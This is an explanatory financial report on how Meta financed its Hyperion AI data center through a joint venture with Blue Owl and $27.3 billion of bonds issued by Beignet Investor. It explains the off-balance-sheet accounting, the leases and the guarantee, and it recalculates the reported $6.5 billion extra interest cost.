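# Meta's Off-Balance-Sheet Financing of the Hyperion Data Center

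## What was reported, and what does it mean to keep debt off a balance sheet?

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to supply computing power for artificial intelligence. Meta owns a fifth of it, and funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest. Meta will rent the buildings once construction ends. A separate company that exists only for this transaction raised most of the money by selling bonds to investors in October 2025. Because that company is the borrower, the debt does not appear among Meta's own debts.

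In February 2026, the London business newspaper City AM reported in *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that Meta was paying roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs to keep $27 billion of borrowing for AI infrastructure off its balance sheet. City AM did not explain how it calculated the figure, but the investment newsletter findvalue23, in *Study*, gets the same sum from about one percentage point of extra interest on $27 billion over 24 years, or about $270 million a year if spread evenly. By comparison, Meta's profit for the first three months of 2026 was $26.8 billion.

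Coverage of the deal also mentions $26 billion and $30 billion. Meta was seeking $26 billion of debt in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The bonds eventually totaled $27.3 billion, close to the estimated cost of developing the campus. The figure of about $30 billion includes money from the owners as well as the lenders.

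### The campus

Hyperion occupies 2,250 acres in the northeast of the state. The plans include nearly 4 million square feet of data center space in at least nine buildings, with construction continuing through 2030, according to Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*. Business Standard gave a completion date of 2029, the year Meta's leases begin. The first stage should support 2 gigawatts of computing, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, and the energy company Entergy is developing a gas-fired plant next door to supply some of that power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the site could eventually pass 5 gigawatts. As the plans have expanded, the expected cost has risen from $10 billion to over $50 billion in under two years, as Stan reported in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (2026).

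The $27 billion covers the buildings and what Meta's announcement (2025) calls "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". That is nearly $7,000 per square foot, far more than an ordinary commercial building costs, because the site uses so much electricity. Almost all the power that computer chips draw turns into heat, so a site that takes in 2 gigawatts must also remove about 2 gigawatts of heat. It also needs transformers, switchgear and backup supplies to keep the current steady, and fiber-optic lines to move data in and out.

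Meta's list does not include chips. Technology companies generally buy them when they take control of a finished building, and the main components last four to six years, according to Moody's in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Moody's, a credit rating agency, looked at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which are hyperscalers, or companies that run computing at very large scale. This later purchase can cost more than the building. Meta's quarterly report for the period to March 31, 2026 lists servers and network equipment that had cost $106 billion, compared with $58.8 billion for all its buildings (Meta, 2026).

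### Balance sheets, bonds, ratings and leases

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and its debts and other obligations (its liabilities) on a particular day. Equity, the owners' share, is what remains after subtracting liabilities from assets. At the end of March 2026, Meta had long-term debt of $58.75 billion and equity of $243.7 billion. Adding the $27.3 billion of Hyperion bonds would have raised the debt figure by 46%.

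Lenders and shareholders read a balance sheet largely to judge leverage, or how much a company has borrowed relative to its size. An "off-balance-sheet" obligation is not listed there, although the company may describe it in the explanatory notes that accompany the figures.

Companies that want to borrow a great deal usually sell bonds. A bond is a promise to pay interest at a fixed rate, the coupon, and to repay the sum borrowed, the face value. Investors can resell bonds to one another at prices that change over time. The yield is the return a buyer earns at the price paid, so it falls when the price rises. The Hyperion bonds carry a coupon of 6.58% and sold at face value, so the first buyers' yield was also 6.58%. Bisnow reported that the price soon rose in trading to more than $1.10 per dollar of face value. Someone who pays $1.10 collects 6.58 cents a year, which is about 6% of the price,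 but the yield is somewhat lower because the borrower will repay only $1.

The yield investors demand depends partly on how likely they think the borrower is to pay. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of that likelihood. Moody's defines the credit risk it rates as the chance that a borrower will not meet its obligations when due, together with the loss lenders would then suffer. Its competitor S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, the fifth-highest grade on S&P's scale and one step below its rating of Meta. Yet Fortune (2025) noted that the bonds' yield at issue was closer to what "junk" borrowers pay, those with ratings too low to count as investment grade. The reported $6.5 billion comes from this mismatch between a strong rating and a high coupon.

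A lease is a contract to use someone else's property for a set time in return for rent. US accounting rules require a tenant to record a liability for the rent it has promised to pay, but only once the lease begins. The liability covers a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which in practice means a probability above 70%, as Lichtenberg explained in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (2026). American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Leases for AI data centers are often shorter, to match the life of the chips, and give the tenant a right to renew. Meta has leased the Hyperion buildings for four years each, with options that could extend its stay to 20 years.

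### One warehouse, two ways to pay for it

Suppose a firm has assets of $200 and debts of $50, which leaves equity of $150. It wants a warehouse that costs $100 to build.

The firm could borrow the $100 at 6% interest and build the warehouse itself. Or a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity created for a single transaction, could borrow the $100 at the same rate and build it. The firm would not control the vehicle. It would lease the warehouse for four years at $10 a year, with a right to renew.

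| | Firm borrows and builds | Firm rents, before the lease begins | Firm rents, once the lease begins | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other assets | $200 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Warehouse | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Right to use the warehouse | $0 | $0 | $35 | $0 |
| **Total assets** | **$300** | **$200** | **$235** | **$100** |
| Borrowing | $150 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Lease liability | $0 | $0 | $35 | $0 |
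| Equity | $150 | $150 | $150 | $0 |

The $35 is the value today of four yearly payments of $10. A payment due in a year's time is worth less than one due now, so accountants discount each of them, here at 6%:

10/1.06 + 10/1.06² + 10/1.06³ + 10/1.06⁴ ≈ 35

If the firm builds the warehouse itself, its debt equals half of its assets. If it rents, the share is a quarter during construction and 36% after the firm moves in, counting the lease as debt. The firm uses the same warehouse in the same way in every case. Hyperion currently matches the table's second column, because its leases do not start until 2029.

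Four years of rent will not fully repay the vehicle's lenders. After interest, the $40 of rent reduces the vehicle's debt only from $100 to $82.50. The rest must come from a renewal by the firm, a new tenant or a sale. Lenders would hesitate to put $100 into a specialized building on those terms, so the firm promises that if it leaves after four years and the warehouse is then worth less than $82.50, it will pay the difference. This promise is called a residual value guarantee. Meta gave one for Hyperion, and it set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law.

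If the market for warehouses collapses and the building is worth $50 after four years, the firm pays $32.50 when it leaves. Had it borrowed to build the warehouse itself and repaid the loan at the same pace, it would own a $50 building and still owe $82.50, which is the same loss. The guarantee therefore exposes the tenant to a fall in prices as much as ownership would. If the warehouse were instead worth $120, an owner could sell it and keep $37.50 after repaying the loan, but a tenant would leave that gain to whoever owns the vehicle. In return, the tenant can leave a building that has kept its value without having to find a buyer.

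The firm's balance sheet leaves out most of this. The warehouse doesn't appear on it before the lease begins. Afterwards $35 appears, and the guarantee stays out of the liabilities unless a payment under it becomes probable. The vehicle's balance sheet lists $100 of debt against a single building, with no equity to absorb a loss, which makes the vehicle look like a risky borrower. The figures don't show that a much larger firm is paying the rent and has insured the lenders against a fall in the building's price. A reader would need the contracts, or the notes that describe them, to see who would bear which losses.

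The warehouse example fits Hyperion only roughly, because Meta is a part-owner as well as the tenant, and its guarantee is capped, comes with conditions, and shrinks over time.

### Legal, disclosed and disputed

City AM called the accounting "legal and disclosed", and the record supports both claims. Meta's auditor, EY, approved Meta's decision to leave the venture out of its accounts. As IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) pointed out, EY also marked the question as a critical audit matter, a label for items that required especially difficult judgment. Meta describes the venture, the leases and the guarantee in the notes to its accounts and gives a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion. The balance sheet itself shows the deal as an investment of $2.37 billion, the value of Meta's share in the venture.

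Commentators have still compared this kind of financing to that of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using off-balance-sheet entities to mislead investors about its debts. Stanciuc (2026) made the comparison in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, which reported a study by the newspaper Nikkei of the five large technology companies, but said that everything the companies had done was legal. The comparison is weak for Hyperion because Meta's investors can look up what the company owes, if they know where to look, while Enron's investors had no way to find out.

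The serious disagreement is over whether the accounts reflect who bears the risk. In January 2026, senators asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for an investigation of AI-related debt in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Using Hyperion as their example, they argued that the structure lets Meta appear "healthier and less leveraged than it actually is", and so borrow more than it otherwise could. They noted that Meta announced up to $30 billion of ordinary bonds within days of the deal becoming public. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) reports that Meta secured about $60 billion in October 2025, half of which will not show up as debt on its balance sheet. The timing fits the senators' argument but doesn't prove it, because a company with Meta's profits could very likely have sold the ordinary bonds anyway.

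Others are less worried. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that such arrangements look modest compared with the cash the big technology companies bring in, and that firms publishing such large spending forecasts are hardly hiding their ambitions. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, disputed that these companies had escaped a liability "through structuring". He told Lichtenberg that they have not yet received the buildings and will take on the liability when they do.

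Gonzales was speaking of the $662 billion in leases that the five companies had signed but not yet begun, and for those he is right. The defense covers only part of Hyperion. When its leases start, Meta must record the rent for the first four years, a commitment of about $12.3 billion before discounting. It does not have to record the renewal years unless it is reasonably certain to stay, or the guarantee unless it will probably leave and owe money. As Gonzales's own report for Moody's explains, a tenant that expects to renew but cannot be sure may leave out both, even though it will owe more rent if it stays and may owe money on the guarantee if it leaves. IFR asked, "how can something be off-balance sheet while being so clearly on risk?" In October 2026, The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) was still using Hyperion as its main example of debt that sits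 outside a company's accounts.

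## Who owns, lends, builds and rents in the Hyperion deal?

Hyperion was Meta's own construction project until October 2025, when Meta moved it into the joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl. The venture pays for construction, mostly with money from Beignet Investor LLC, the special purpose vehicle that sold the bonds.

| Party | What it puts in | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Land and unfinished buildings, 20% of development costs, management of the construction, rent from 2029, a guarantee of the campus's value | 20% of the venture, about $3 billion of cash at the start, use of the campus |
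| Blue Owl's funds | About $2.5 billion to $3 billion of equity | An 80% stake in the venture, held through Beignet Investor, and the income left after bond payments |
| Beignet Investor | 80% of development costs, out of the funds' equity and the bond money | Cash from the venture, which it uses to pay the bondholders and then Blue Owl's funds |
| Bond investors | $27.3 billion | Interest of 6.581% a year, and repayment in installments by May 2049 |
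| The venture | A finished campus | Meta's rent |

### Meta's land becomes a shared project

Meta contributed land and "construction in progress", the accounting term for buildings not yet ready to use. It had already classified both as held for sale. The partners agreed to split development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes, which comes to about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's side and $5.4 billion for Meta.

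When Meta announced a similar venture with the asset manager BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, it valued the property it would contribute at about $2.3 billion. It published no such value for Hyperion, but other figures allow an estimate. Meta said that Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion of cash into the venture, and that the venture paid about $3 billion out to Meta. Meta (2026) later recorded the payment as $2.554 billion in its results for 2025. That left roughly $4.45 billion of the cash in the venture. If the $7 billion bought exactly 80% of what the venture then held, the sums are:

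- Everything in the venture: 7 ÷ 0.8 = $8.75 billion
- Land and unfinished buildings: 8.75 − 4.45 = $4.3 billion
- Meta's 20% stake: 8.75 × 0.2 = $1.75 billion

Meta's accounts list its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of December 2025, so the estimate is probably close. Meta had contributed about $4.3 billion of property, far more than its one-fifth share of the venture required at that stage. On these numbers, the cash payment to Meta refunded the difference.

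Two other accounts differ. The Wall Street Journal, in an extract that the investment manager Marcellus published, said Meta received its 20% for $1.3 billion it had already spent. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned wiki entry, treats the payment as repaying everything Meta had spent, with some cash left over. This depends on a guess that Meta had spent $2 billion to $3 billion.

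Meta will have to put much of the money back into the venture. Its maximum possible loss, which it reported as $45.99 billion for March 2026, consists of its stake, the first leases, the guarantee and its future contributions to the venture. Subtracting the first three leaves about $3.3 billion in future contributions. Adding the stake's carrying value at the time, $2.37 billion, gives about $5.7 billion, close to Meta's 20% share of the costs.

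### Which company is Beignet?

Many reports call the joint venture itself Beignet, including *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Goldman, 2025) and the Journal's. The technology news site The Information describes Beignet Investor as a joint venture that Meta formed with Blue Owl. If these reports were right, Meta would own a fifth of the company that borrowed the $27.3 billion.

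The lawyers who worked on the deal describe it differently. Clifford Chance (2025) advised the bond manager Pimco, the largest lender, and Milbank (2025) advised Morgan Stanley, the bank that sold the bonds. Both firms wrote that Blue Owl's funds sold the securities to raise capital "that will be invested into a joint venture" with Meta. *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*, by Blue Owl's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, also includes the debt in the capital the funds raised. Similarly, S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) says Beignet issued the debt "to finance its partnership with Meta", which makes Beignet one of the partners rather than the partnership itself.

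An earlier deal between the chipmaker Intel and the investment firm Brookfield has the same design. In 2022 the companies agreed to share the cost of two factories in Arizona. According to S&P Global (2024), Brookfield created a company, Foundry JV Holdco, to make its investment, and a separate joint venture, Arizona Fab, was to build and run the factories.

The lawyers' version is more reliable, since the three firms had different clients and had all worked on the contracts. Blue Owl's funds therefore hold their 80% of the venture through Beignet, which is a separate company. findvalue23, summarizing an S&P chart, names Laidley as the owner of the campus but also has Meta owning 20% of Beignet, which doesn't fit what the lawyers wrote.

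The bond investors have lent to Beignet, one of the venture's owners, which can pay them only when it receives cash from the venture. Their money goes to Beignet, then to the venture, and then to the contractors. Rent will later go from the venture to Beignet and then to the investors.

### The terms of the bonds

Beignet priced its bonds on October 16, 2025, five days before Meta announced the venture. According to MTS, the bonds total $27.294 billion and have a coupon of 6.581%, with the last payment due on May 30, 2049. Their yield was 225 basis points (2.25 percentage points) above that of US Treasury bonds, which was about 4.33%. S&P rated the bonds A+. It was the only agency to rate them, which is unusual for an issue of this size.

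Most large companies sell bonds that pay only interest until the final day, when the borrower returns the whole principal. Beignet's bonds are amortizing, so the borrower repays the principal in installments. The repayment schedule is private, but a simple assumption gives an idea of the sums. If Beignet makes 20 equal yearly payments between mid-2029 and mid-2049, each one is:

27.294 × 0.06581 ÷ (1 − 1.06581⁻²⁰) ≈ $2.49 billion

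About $1.80 billion of the first payment would be interest and $0.70 billion principal. As with a home mortgage, the principal part grows each year. When Meta's first leases run out in 2033, after four payments, Beignet would still owe about $24.2 billion. The average dollar of the loan would be outstanding for about 16 years, compared with 23.6 years between the sale and the last payment.

The installments helped sell the bonds. According to MTS, one buyer told IFR that they were "an extremely attractive feature" because investors get principal back even if data centers run into trouble later. According to findvalue23, Meta's leases begin on June 1, 2029, and last 20 years if Meta renews them every time, so the final rent period and the bonds would end together.

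Beignet sold the bonds privately under Rule 144A, a US regulation that lets companies sell securities to large institutions without registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion for the investment-grade part of this little-known market, compared with $8 trillion of registered investment-grade bonds. Because the sale was private, there is no public prospectus, and outsiders have had to piece the deal together from Meta's filings, S&P's comments, law firms' announcements and press reports. This probably explains some of the confusion over Beignet.

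### The lenders

Pimco bought about $18 billion of the bonds, or two-thirds of the total. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Goldman. Several of its iShares exchange-traded funds hold the bonds, Walter-Warner (2025) reported, so ordinary savers who own those funds have indirectly lent a little to Hyperion. Other institutions bought the remaining $6 billion or so. A Morgan Stanley banker told IFR that the deal had "a low double-digit number of investors", which works out to an average of more than $1 billion each.

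Pimco sold a small part of its holding, more than $1 billion of the bonds, within about a week to lock in a gain, according to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*.

A lender that provides two-thirds of a loan can bargain over its terms in a way that a buyer of ordinary corporate bonds cannot. Andrew Keches, a credit analyst at Barclays, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that large anchor investors will probably accept some concentration of risk if they can help establish a market, and mentioned their influence over a deal's documents. Pimco's chief investment officer, Dan Ivascyn, was cautious about AI infrastructure in general in 2026, calling it "not a sector where we want to be overweight". Pimco's willingness to put $18 billion into one campus suggests that it was relying more on Meta than on the prospects of data centers.

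Morgan Stanley worked on both sides of the deal, as Meta's only financial adviser and as the only bank selling the bonds for Blue Owl's side.

### How much did Blue Owl put in?

Meta says Blue Owl initially contributed $7 billion in cash, more than twice what the press reported. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reports about $2.5 billion of equity from Blue Owl, and the Journal reports an investment of about $3 billion.

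The figures probably measure money at different points. Blue Owl's funds put their equity into Beignet, where it was combined with money from the bonds. Meta counted cash when it reached the venture, whatever its source. If $2.5 billion to $3 billion of the $7 billion was equity, the other $4 billion to $4.5 billion came from bondholders. Meta hinted at this when it announced that debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl was raising.

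MTS instead counts the whole $7 billion as equity, on top of the bonds. Blue Owl's side would then have raised more than $34 billion, but Bloomberg reported a package of almost $30 billion. The smaller equity figure fits that total and means lenders supplied about 92% of Beignet's money. The equity could absorb only a small fall in the campus's value before the lenders were exposed, so they wanted Meta's guarantee.

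Beignet also raised more than its share of the development costs. Its 80% share is about $21.6 billion, but it raised nearly $30 billion. The most likely use for most of the extra $8 billion is interest. Beignet owes its bondholders about $1.8 billion a year from the day of the sale, and Meta pays no rent until 2029. The interest over those three and a half years or more comes to over $6 billion, and lenders to construction projects commonly let the borrower set aside part of the loan to cover it. Fees and reserves could account for the rest. Beignet can also earn some return on bond money that the venture does not need yet. On this reading, it is partly a coincidence that the bond issue and the cost of the campus are both about $27 billion.

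### Who pays if construction runs late?

Meta manages the construction for the venture. The specialist firms named in Meta's announcement, including the engineering firm Arup and the insurance broker Marsh, were working for Meta.

Beignet owes bond interest whether or not the buildings are ready, so a late opening could ruin it if the rent depended on the opening date. Assuming equal payments, a year without rent would leave Beignet about $2.5 billion short, roughly as much as Blue Owl's funds invested.

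Hyperion's leases appear to protect its lenders if construction runs late. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Pimco's lawyers at Clifford Chance, sorts recent data center financings by how closely the bond's rating follows the tenant's. It places Hyperion in the group with the closest match, where a highly rated technology company takes the whole campus on a "date-certain" lease. Rent on such a lease starts on an agreed date even if the landlord has not finished the building. In weaker deals, the lenders bear some of the risk of late completion, so the bonds are rated lower.

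A tenant that pays rent on unfinished buildings will want compensation. Clifford Chance describes one way to provide it without endangering the bonds. The tenant pays full rent, the landlord pays the lenders from it, and the tenant then receives a credit from the remaining cash before the owners take any profit. According to findvalue23's summary of S&P's chart, Hyperion has a similar arrangement, in which Meta pays in full from the start date and recovers the credits gradually. If so, a delay would first cost Meta, which would be paying rent on buildings it could not use, and later Blue Owl's funds, whose income would shrink while Meta recovered its credits. The bondholders would still receive their payments on time.

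A fixed start date does not protect lenders if the tenant leaves early. Meta's leases run until the bonds mature only if Meta renews them four times, although a Clifford Chance briefing describes the leases in Hyperion's group as running until then. Rating agencies usually give little credit for renewals that a tenant can refuse, and the briefing cites 15 years as a common first term for a data center lease. Hyperion's lenders accepted a four-year first term because they had Meta's guarantee.

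### Who pays if construction costs too much?

Meta's filings are less clear about cost overruns. Each partner has committed to fund its share of an estimated budget, but the filings don't specify what happens if the estimate proves too low. Partners in large projects often settle this in advance. In the Intel deal, the $29.4 billion budget included $400 million of commitments to cover overruns, according to S&P Global.

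According to findvalue23's summary of the S&P chart, Meta covers Hyperion's costs above 105% of the budget. On a budget of $27 billion, the partners would share the first $1.35 billion of any overrun, presumably in proportion to their stakes, and Meta would pay the rest. This rule would be sensible because Meta manages the work and will use the buildings. If Blue Owl's side had to pay 80 cents of every extra dollar, Meta would have little reason to keep costs down. The 105% figure is less certain than the bond's terms or the ownership split because it comes from a newsletter's summary of a private contract.

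An expansion raised Hyperion's expected cost to more than $50 billion, but the additional spending seems to fall outside the venture, because Meta still estimated the venture's development costs at about $27 billion in its report for March 2026. The increase is therefore probably not an overrun in this sense.

*Meta and Blue Owl's Hyperion* (2025), from Proximo, a trade publication on infrastructure lending, called the deal's allocation of risk "pure project finance". In project finance, lenders rely on the income of one project and use contracts to pass its risks to other parties, such as a builder, an operator or a customer. Hyperion follows that pattern, except that Meta is the builder, the operator and the customer. Lenders therefore depend almost entirely on Meta, without the protection against a single company's failure that they would have had if the risks were spread among several.

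### What the rent pays for

Meta's rent for the first four years is $12.3 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. According to the Journal, this money pays the bonds' interest and principal and provides dividends for Blue Owl. It may not have to cover much else, because secondary accounts collected by MTS describe the leases as triple-net, meaning the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance.

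If the bonds are repaid in equal payments of $2.5 billion a year, about $0.6 billion of the rent is left. That would be a return of around 20% a year on Blue Owl's equity, but its funds may not receive all of it, because Meta owns a fifth of the venture. If the venture divides its income in proportion to ownership, about $0.6 billion of the rent goes back to Meta and Beignet receives just under $2.5 billion, slightly less than it needs for the bond payment.

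Investors are unlikely to have bought bonds on those terms, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The rent may rise over time, and repayments of principal may be small in the early years. Or Meta may have agreed to take its share only after the bondholders receive theirs. Without the contracts, nobody outside the deal can work out what Blue Owl's funds will earn.

Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, told the Journal that the firm was aiming for "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return", or the safety of a bond with the profit of an owner. Owners normally earn more than lenders because they take losses first. The Journal reported that Meta's guarantee would cover the bonds as well as Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit, which would explain how Blue Owl's funds could hope for both safety and an owner's profit.

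If Meta renews every lease, the arrangement ends in mid-2049. By then, Beignet will have repaid its bonds and Meta will have no options left to extend. Blue Owl's funds will own four-fifths of a 20-year-old campus that needs a new contract with Meta or another tenant.

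## Where does the $6.5 billion come from, and is it right?

One extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion for 24 years comes to about $6.5 billion. But Beignet repays its bonds in installments, so it won't owe the full amount throughout. On a plausible repayment schedule, the extra point costs about $4.4 billion. A closer comparison with Meta's own bonds gives a wider interest rate gap and a total of about $6 billion, so the reported figure is roughly right, partly by accident. Much of the extra interest falls due in the 2030s and 2040s, so it was worth about $3.8 billion at the time of the sale.

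### The source of the number

City AM's $6.5 billion figure may come from Robin Wigglesworth's Financial Times article of October 30, 2025, published two weeks after Beignet priced its bonds. Bryce (2025) describes the article as a 2,500-word study of the sale in *Facebook Takes A Page From Enron's Playbook*. The link to the Financial Times is only a guess, because the passages Bryce quotes discuss the deal's size and complexity but don't mention $6.5 billion.

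The published calculation, from findvalue23, compares the 6.58% coupon on Beignet's bonds with the 5.44% that Meta's bonds due in 2053 were costing, and calls the difference about 1%:

0.01 × $27 billion × 24 years = $6.48 billion

The difference is actually 1.14 percentage points. Without the rounding, the same method gives a larger answer:

0.0114 × $27 billion × 24 years ≈ $7.4 billion

Other writers also put the gap at about one percentage point. The Wall Street Journal extract published by Marcellus gives 5.5% for Meta's "comparable corporate bond", a gap of 1.08 points. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren, in *Big tech's creative financing is fooling no one*, wrote that the coupon was about a percentage point above that of Meta bonds with a similar life. Neither named the Meta bond used for comparison.

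### A debt that shrinks

The larger error is in the 24 years. Kirkland (2026) calls the issue a "23.6-year bond", counting to the last payment, while MTS gives 23.6 years as the average life of the principal. Both could be right only if Beignet repaid all the principal on the final day. But PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing for AI data centre* describes the debt as fully amortizing, which means Beignet repays the principal in installments, with no large sum left for the end.

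The calculations below again assume 20 equal yearly payments, with the first in mid-2030 and only interest due before mid-2029. Data center loans often follow this pattern. According to findvalue23, the $38 billion in loans for two sites that Oracle will use are interest-only during construction and start to amortize once the sites are operating.

After *n* of the 20 payments, the debt left in billions of dollars is:

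27.294 × (1 − 1.06581^−(20−n)) ÷ (1 − 1.06581^−20)

The last column of the table adds up the extra interest from the date of the sale, using the 1.14-point gap.

| Middle of | Yearly payments made | Debt left | Extra interest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | $27.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2033 | 4 | $24.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2037 | 8 | $20.3 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2041 | 12 | $15.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
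| 2045 | 16 | $8.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 2049 | 20 | $0 | $5.0 billion |

The extra interest is therefore about $5.0 billion, compared with $7.4 billion if the debt never shrank. The published calculation rounds the gap to one point, which lowers these figures to $4.4 billion and $6.5 billion. Because it treats the debt as constant, it overstates the extra interest by nearly half.

Other repayment schedules change the result only moderately. If Beignet repaid the same amount of principal every year from 2030, with total payments falling over time, the extra interest at 1.14 points would be about $4.4 billion. If it made equal payments from the day of the sale, the extra interest would be about $4.7 billion, though Beignet has no rent to fund those payments before 2029. Leaving more of the principal to the 2040s would push the extra interest above $5.0 billion.

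### What the extra interest was worth at the sale

Even $5.0 billion overstates the burden, because Meta could invest the money until each payment is due. The payments can be discounted to their value in October 2025, as with the warehouse rent. At 5.5% a year, close to Meta's long-term borrowing rate, the $5.0 billion was worth about $3.2 billion and the $4.4 billion about $2.8 billion.

The $3.2 billion is equivalent to an upfront fee of about 12% of the amount borrowed. That is a large fee for a company that could borrow on ordinary terms, but it is about half the reported $6.5 billion.

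### Which of Meta's bonds makes a fair comparison?

The bond that findvalue23 used falls due four years after Beignet's last payment and repays all its principal at the end, so its buyers lend for nearly 28 years. The average dollar lent to Beignet is repaid after about 16 years. Investors usually want a higher yield for lending longer, so Meta would probably have paid less than 5.44% to borrow for 16 years, and the gap is probably larger than this comparison suggests.

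Spreads over US Treasury bonds largely avoid this problem, because bankers usually measure each bond against Treasuries of similar life. Beignet's spread was 225 basis points. Two weeks later, Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds in six parts. The DESK's *Origination* (2025) lists spreads of 78 basis points on the 10-year bonds, 88 on the 20-year, 98 on the 30-year and 110 on the 40-year. The 20-year bonds are the closest match to Beignet's average life of 16 years, and the gap between their spread and Beignet's is 1.37 percentage points.

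| Comparison | Gap | Extra interest to 2049 | Value in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published gap, rounded | 1.00 point | $4.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Yield on Meta's 2053 bonds | 1.14 points | $5.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Spread on Meta's 20-year bonds | 1.37 points | $6.0 billion | $3.8 billion |

Using Meta's 10-year bonds would give a gap of 1.47 points and a total of $6.5 billion. The published figure therefore matches the top of the range, but only because it overstates the debt and understates the gap, and these two errors nearly cancel out.

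The gap may have been slightly wider still on October 16, when Beignet priced its bonds. PitchBook reported around the time of the $30 billion sale that the spread on Meta's bonds due in 2054 had risen 20 basis points since the start of October, to 94. Some of that rise probably came after Beignet's pricing, as investors became more wary of Meta's debt.

However, these comparisons all assume that Meta could have borrowed another $27 billion at the same price as the first $30 billion. Demand for the first $30 billion was strong, with $125 billion of orders, more than four times the amount on sale, according to The DESK. But when Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds in April 2026, orders peaked at $96 billion, and nearly all the bonds carried higher spreads than in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

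Selling $57 billion of its own bonds in October might have crowded the market and forced Meta to offer a higher rate on all of them. Each extra 0.1 points would have cost $57 million a year. Beignet's extra interest starts at about $374 million a year if the gap is 1.37 points, so the rate on all $57 billion would have had to rise by about 0.65 points before ordinary bonds became as expensive. That seems unlikely, given how many orders Meta turned away, but a smaller increase is plausible and would reduce the true premium.

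### The rise in the bonds' price

Trading in the bonds offers another way to judge the premium. Their price rose to $1.102 about a week after the sale, according to the brokerage Longport. A rise of 10 cents on the dollar across the whole issue comes to about $2.7 billion. Pimco's share was a paper profit of about $2 billion, PE Insights reported.

The gain went to the first buyers and did not lower the cost to Beignet or Meta. On the assumed schedule, someone who paid $1.102 would earn a yield of about 5.6%, which is about one point below the 6.58% Beignet had agreed to pay and only slightly above the 5.44% on Meta's 2053 bonds. Beignet appears to have sold its bonds too cheaply, since other investors were soon willing to lend at almost Meta's own rate.

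The $2.7 billion is also close to the $3.2 billion value of the extra interest, calculated with a 1.14-point gap. The two figures aren't fully independent, because a bond that pays a higher coupon than the market requires will rise in price by roughly the value of the excess. But their closeness still makes the calculation more credible, because the $2.7 billion comes from the prices at which investors traded the bonds, while the $3.2 billion comes from a comparison with Meta's debt and an assumed repayment schedule.

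Beignet might not have been able to sell the whole issue at 5.6%, because that yield is based on trades in a small part of it. Pimco sold a little over $1 billion of its $18 billion, and there may not be enough buyers willing to pay $1.10 per dollar of face value for all $27 billion of the bonds. To raise that much at once, a borrower has to offer a yield high enough to attract lenders who are less keen than the buyers in those small trades.

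The early price also didn't last. In July 2026, another Meta venture sold bonds for a campus in El Paso at 275 basis points over Treasuries, a yield of about 7.5%. Hyperion's bonds were trading at a spread about 50 basis points lower, according to 李 in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That puts their spread back at about 225 basis points, where it was when Beignet sold them, and their yield at around 7%. On the assumed schedule, the price would be about 96 cents on the dollar. Investors who had held their bonds since the sale would have gone from a 10% gain to a small loss, not counting interest.

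This drop weakens the case that Beignet was careless in October 2025, because the 6.58% that lenders insisted on was closer to how the market later priced the debt. But it doesn't change what Meta will pay, because the coupon is fixed.

### What the lenders were paid for

Beignet's bonds differ from Meta's in ways that lenders would normally charge for, regardless of the accounting. City AM, however, called the extra cost "a costly accounting choice", implying that Meta got nothing else for the money.

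One is Meta's right to leave every four years. *The coming debt deluge?*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, likens Hyperion to a synthetic lease, in which a tenant makes short commitments and keeps the debt off its balance sheet but takes on most of an owner's risk through a guarantee. Because of the guarantee, the lenders shouldn't normally lose their principal if Meta leaves, but they could be repaid early. In the Journal's account, Blue Owl would sell the campus and use the money to repay the bonds first. Lenders who had expected to earn 6.58% until 2049 could get their money back in 2033 and might have to lend it again at a lower rate.

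The bonds also depend on a single campus. Meta's ordinary bondholders have a claim on the whole company, while Beignet's must rely on the rent and the guarantee. S&P thought this difference justified a rating only one step lower, but Longport took the high yield to mean that investors wanted to be paid extra for the risk of a data center project.

But the first week of trading is evidence against that explanation. New buyers accepted a yield one point lower, even though the campus was still unfinished and the guarantee hadn't changed. If most of the gap had been payment for those risks, the new buyers should have demanded it too.

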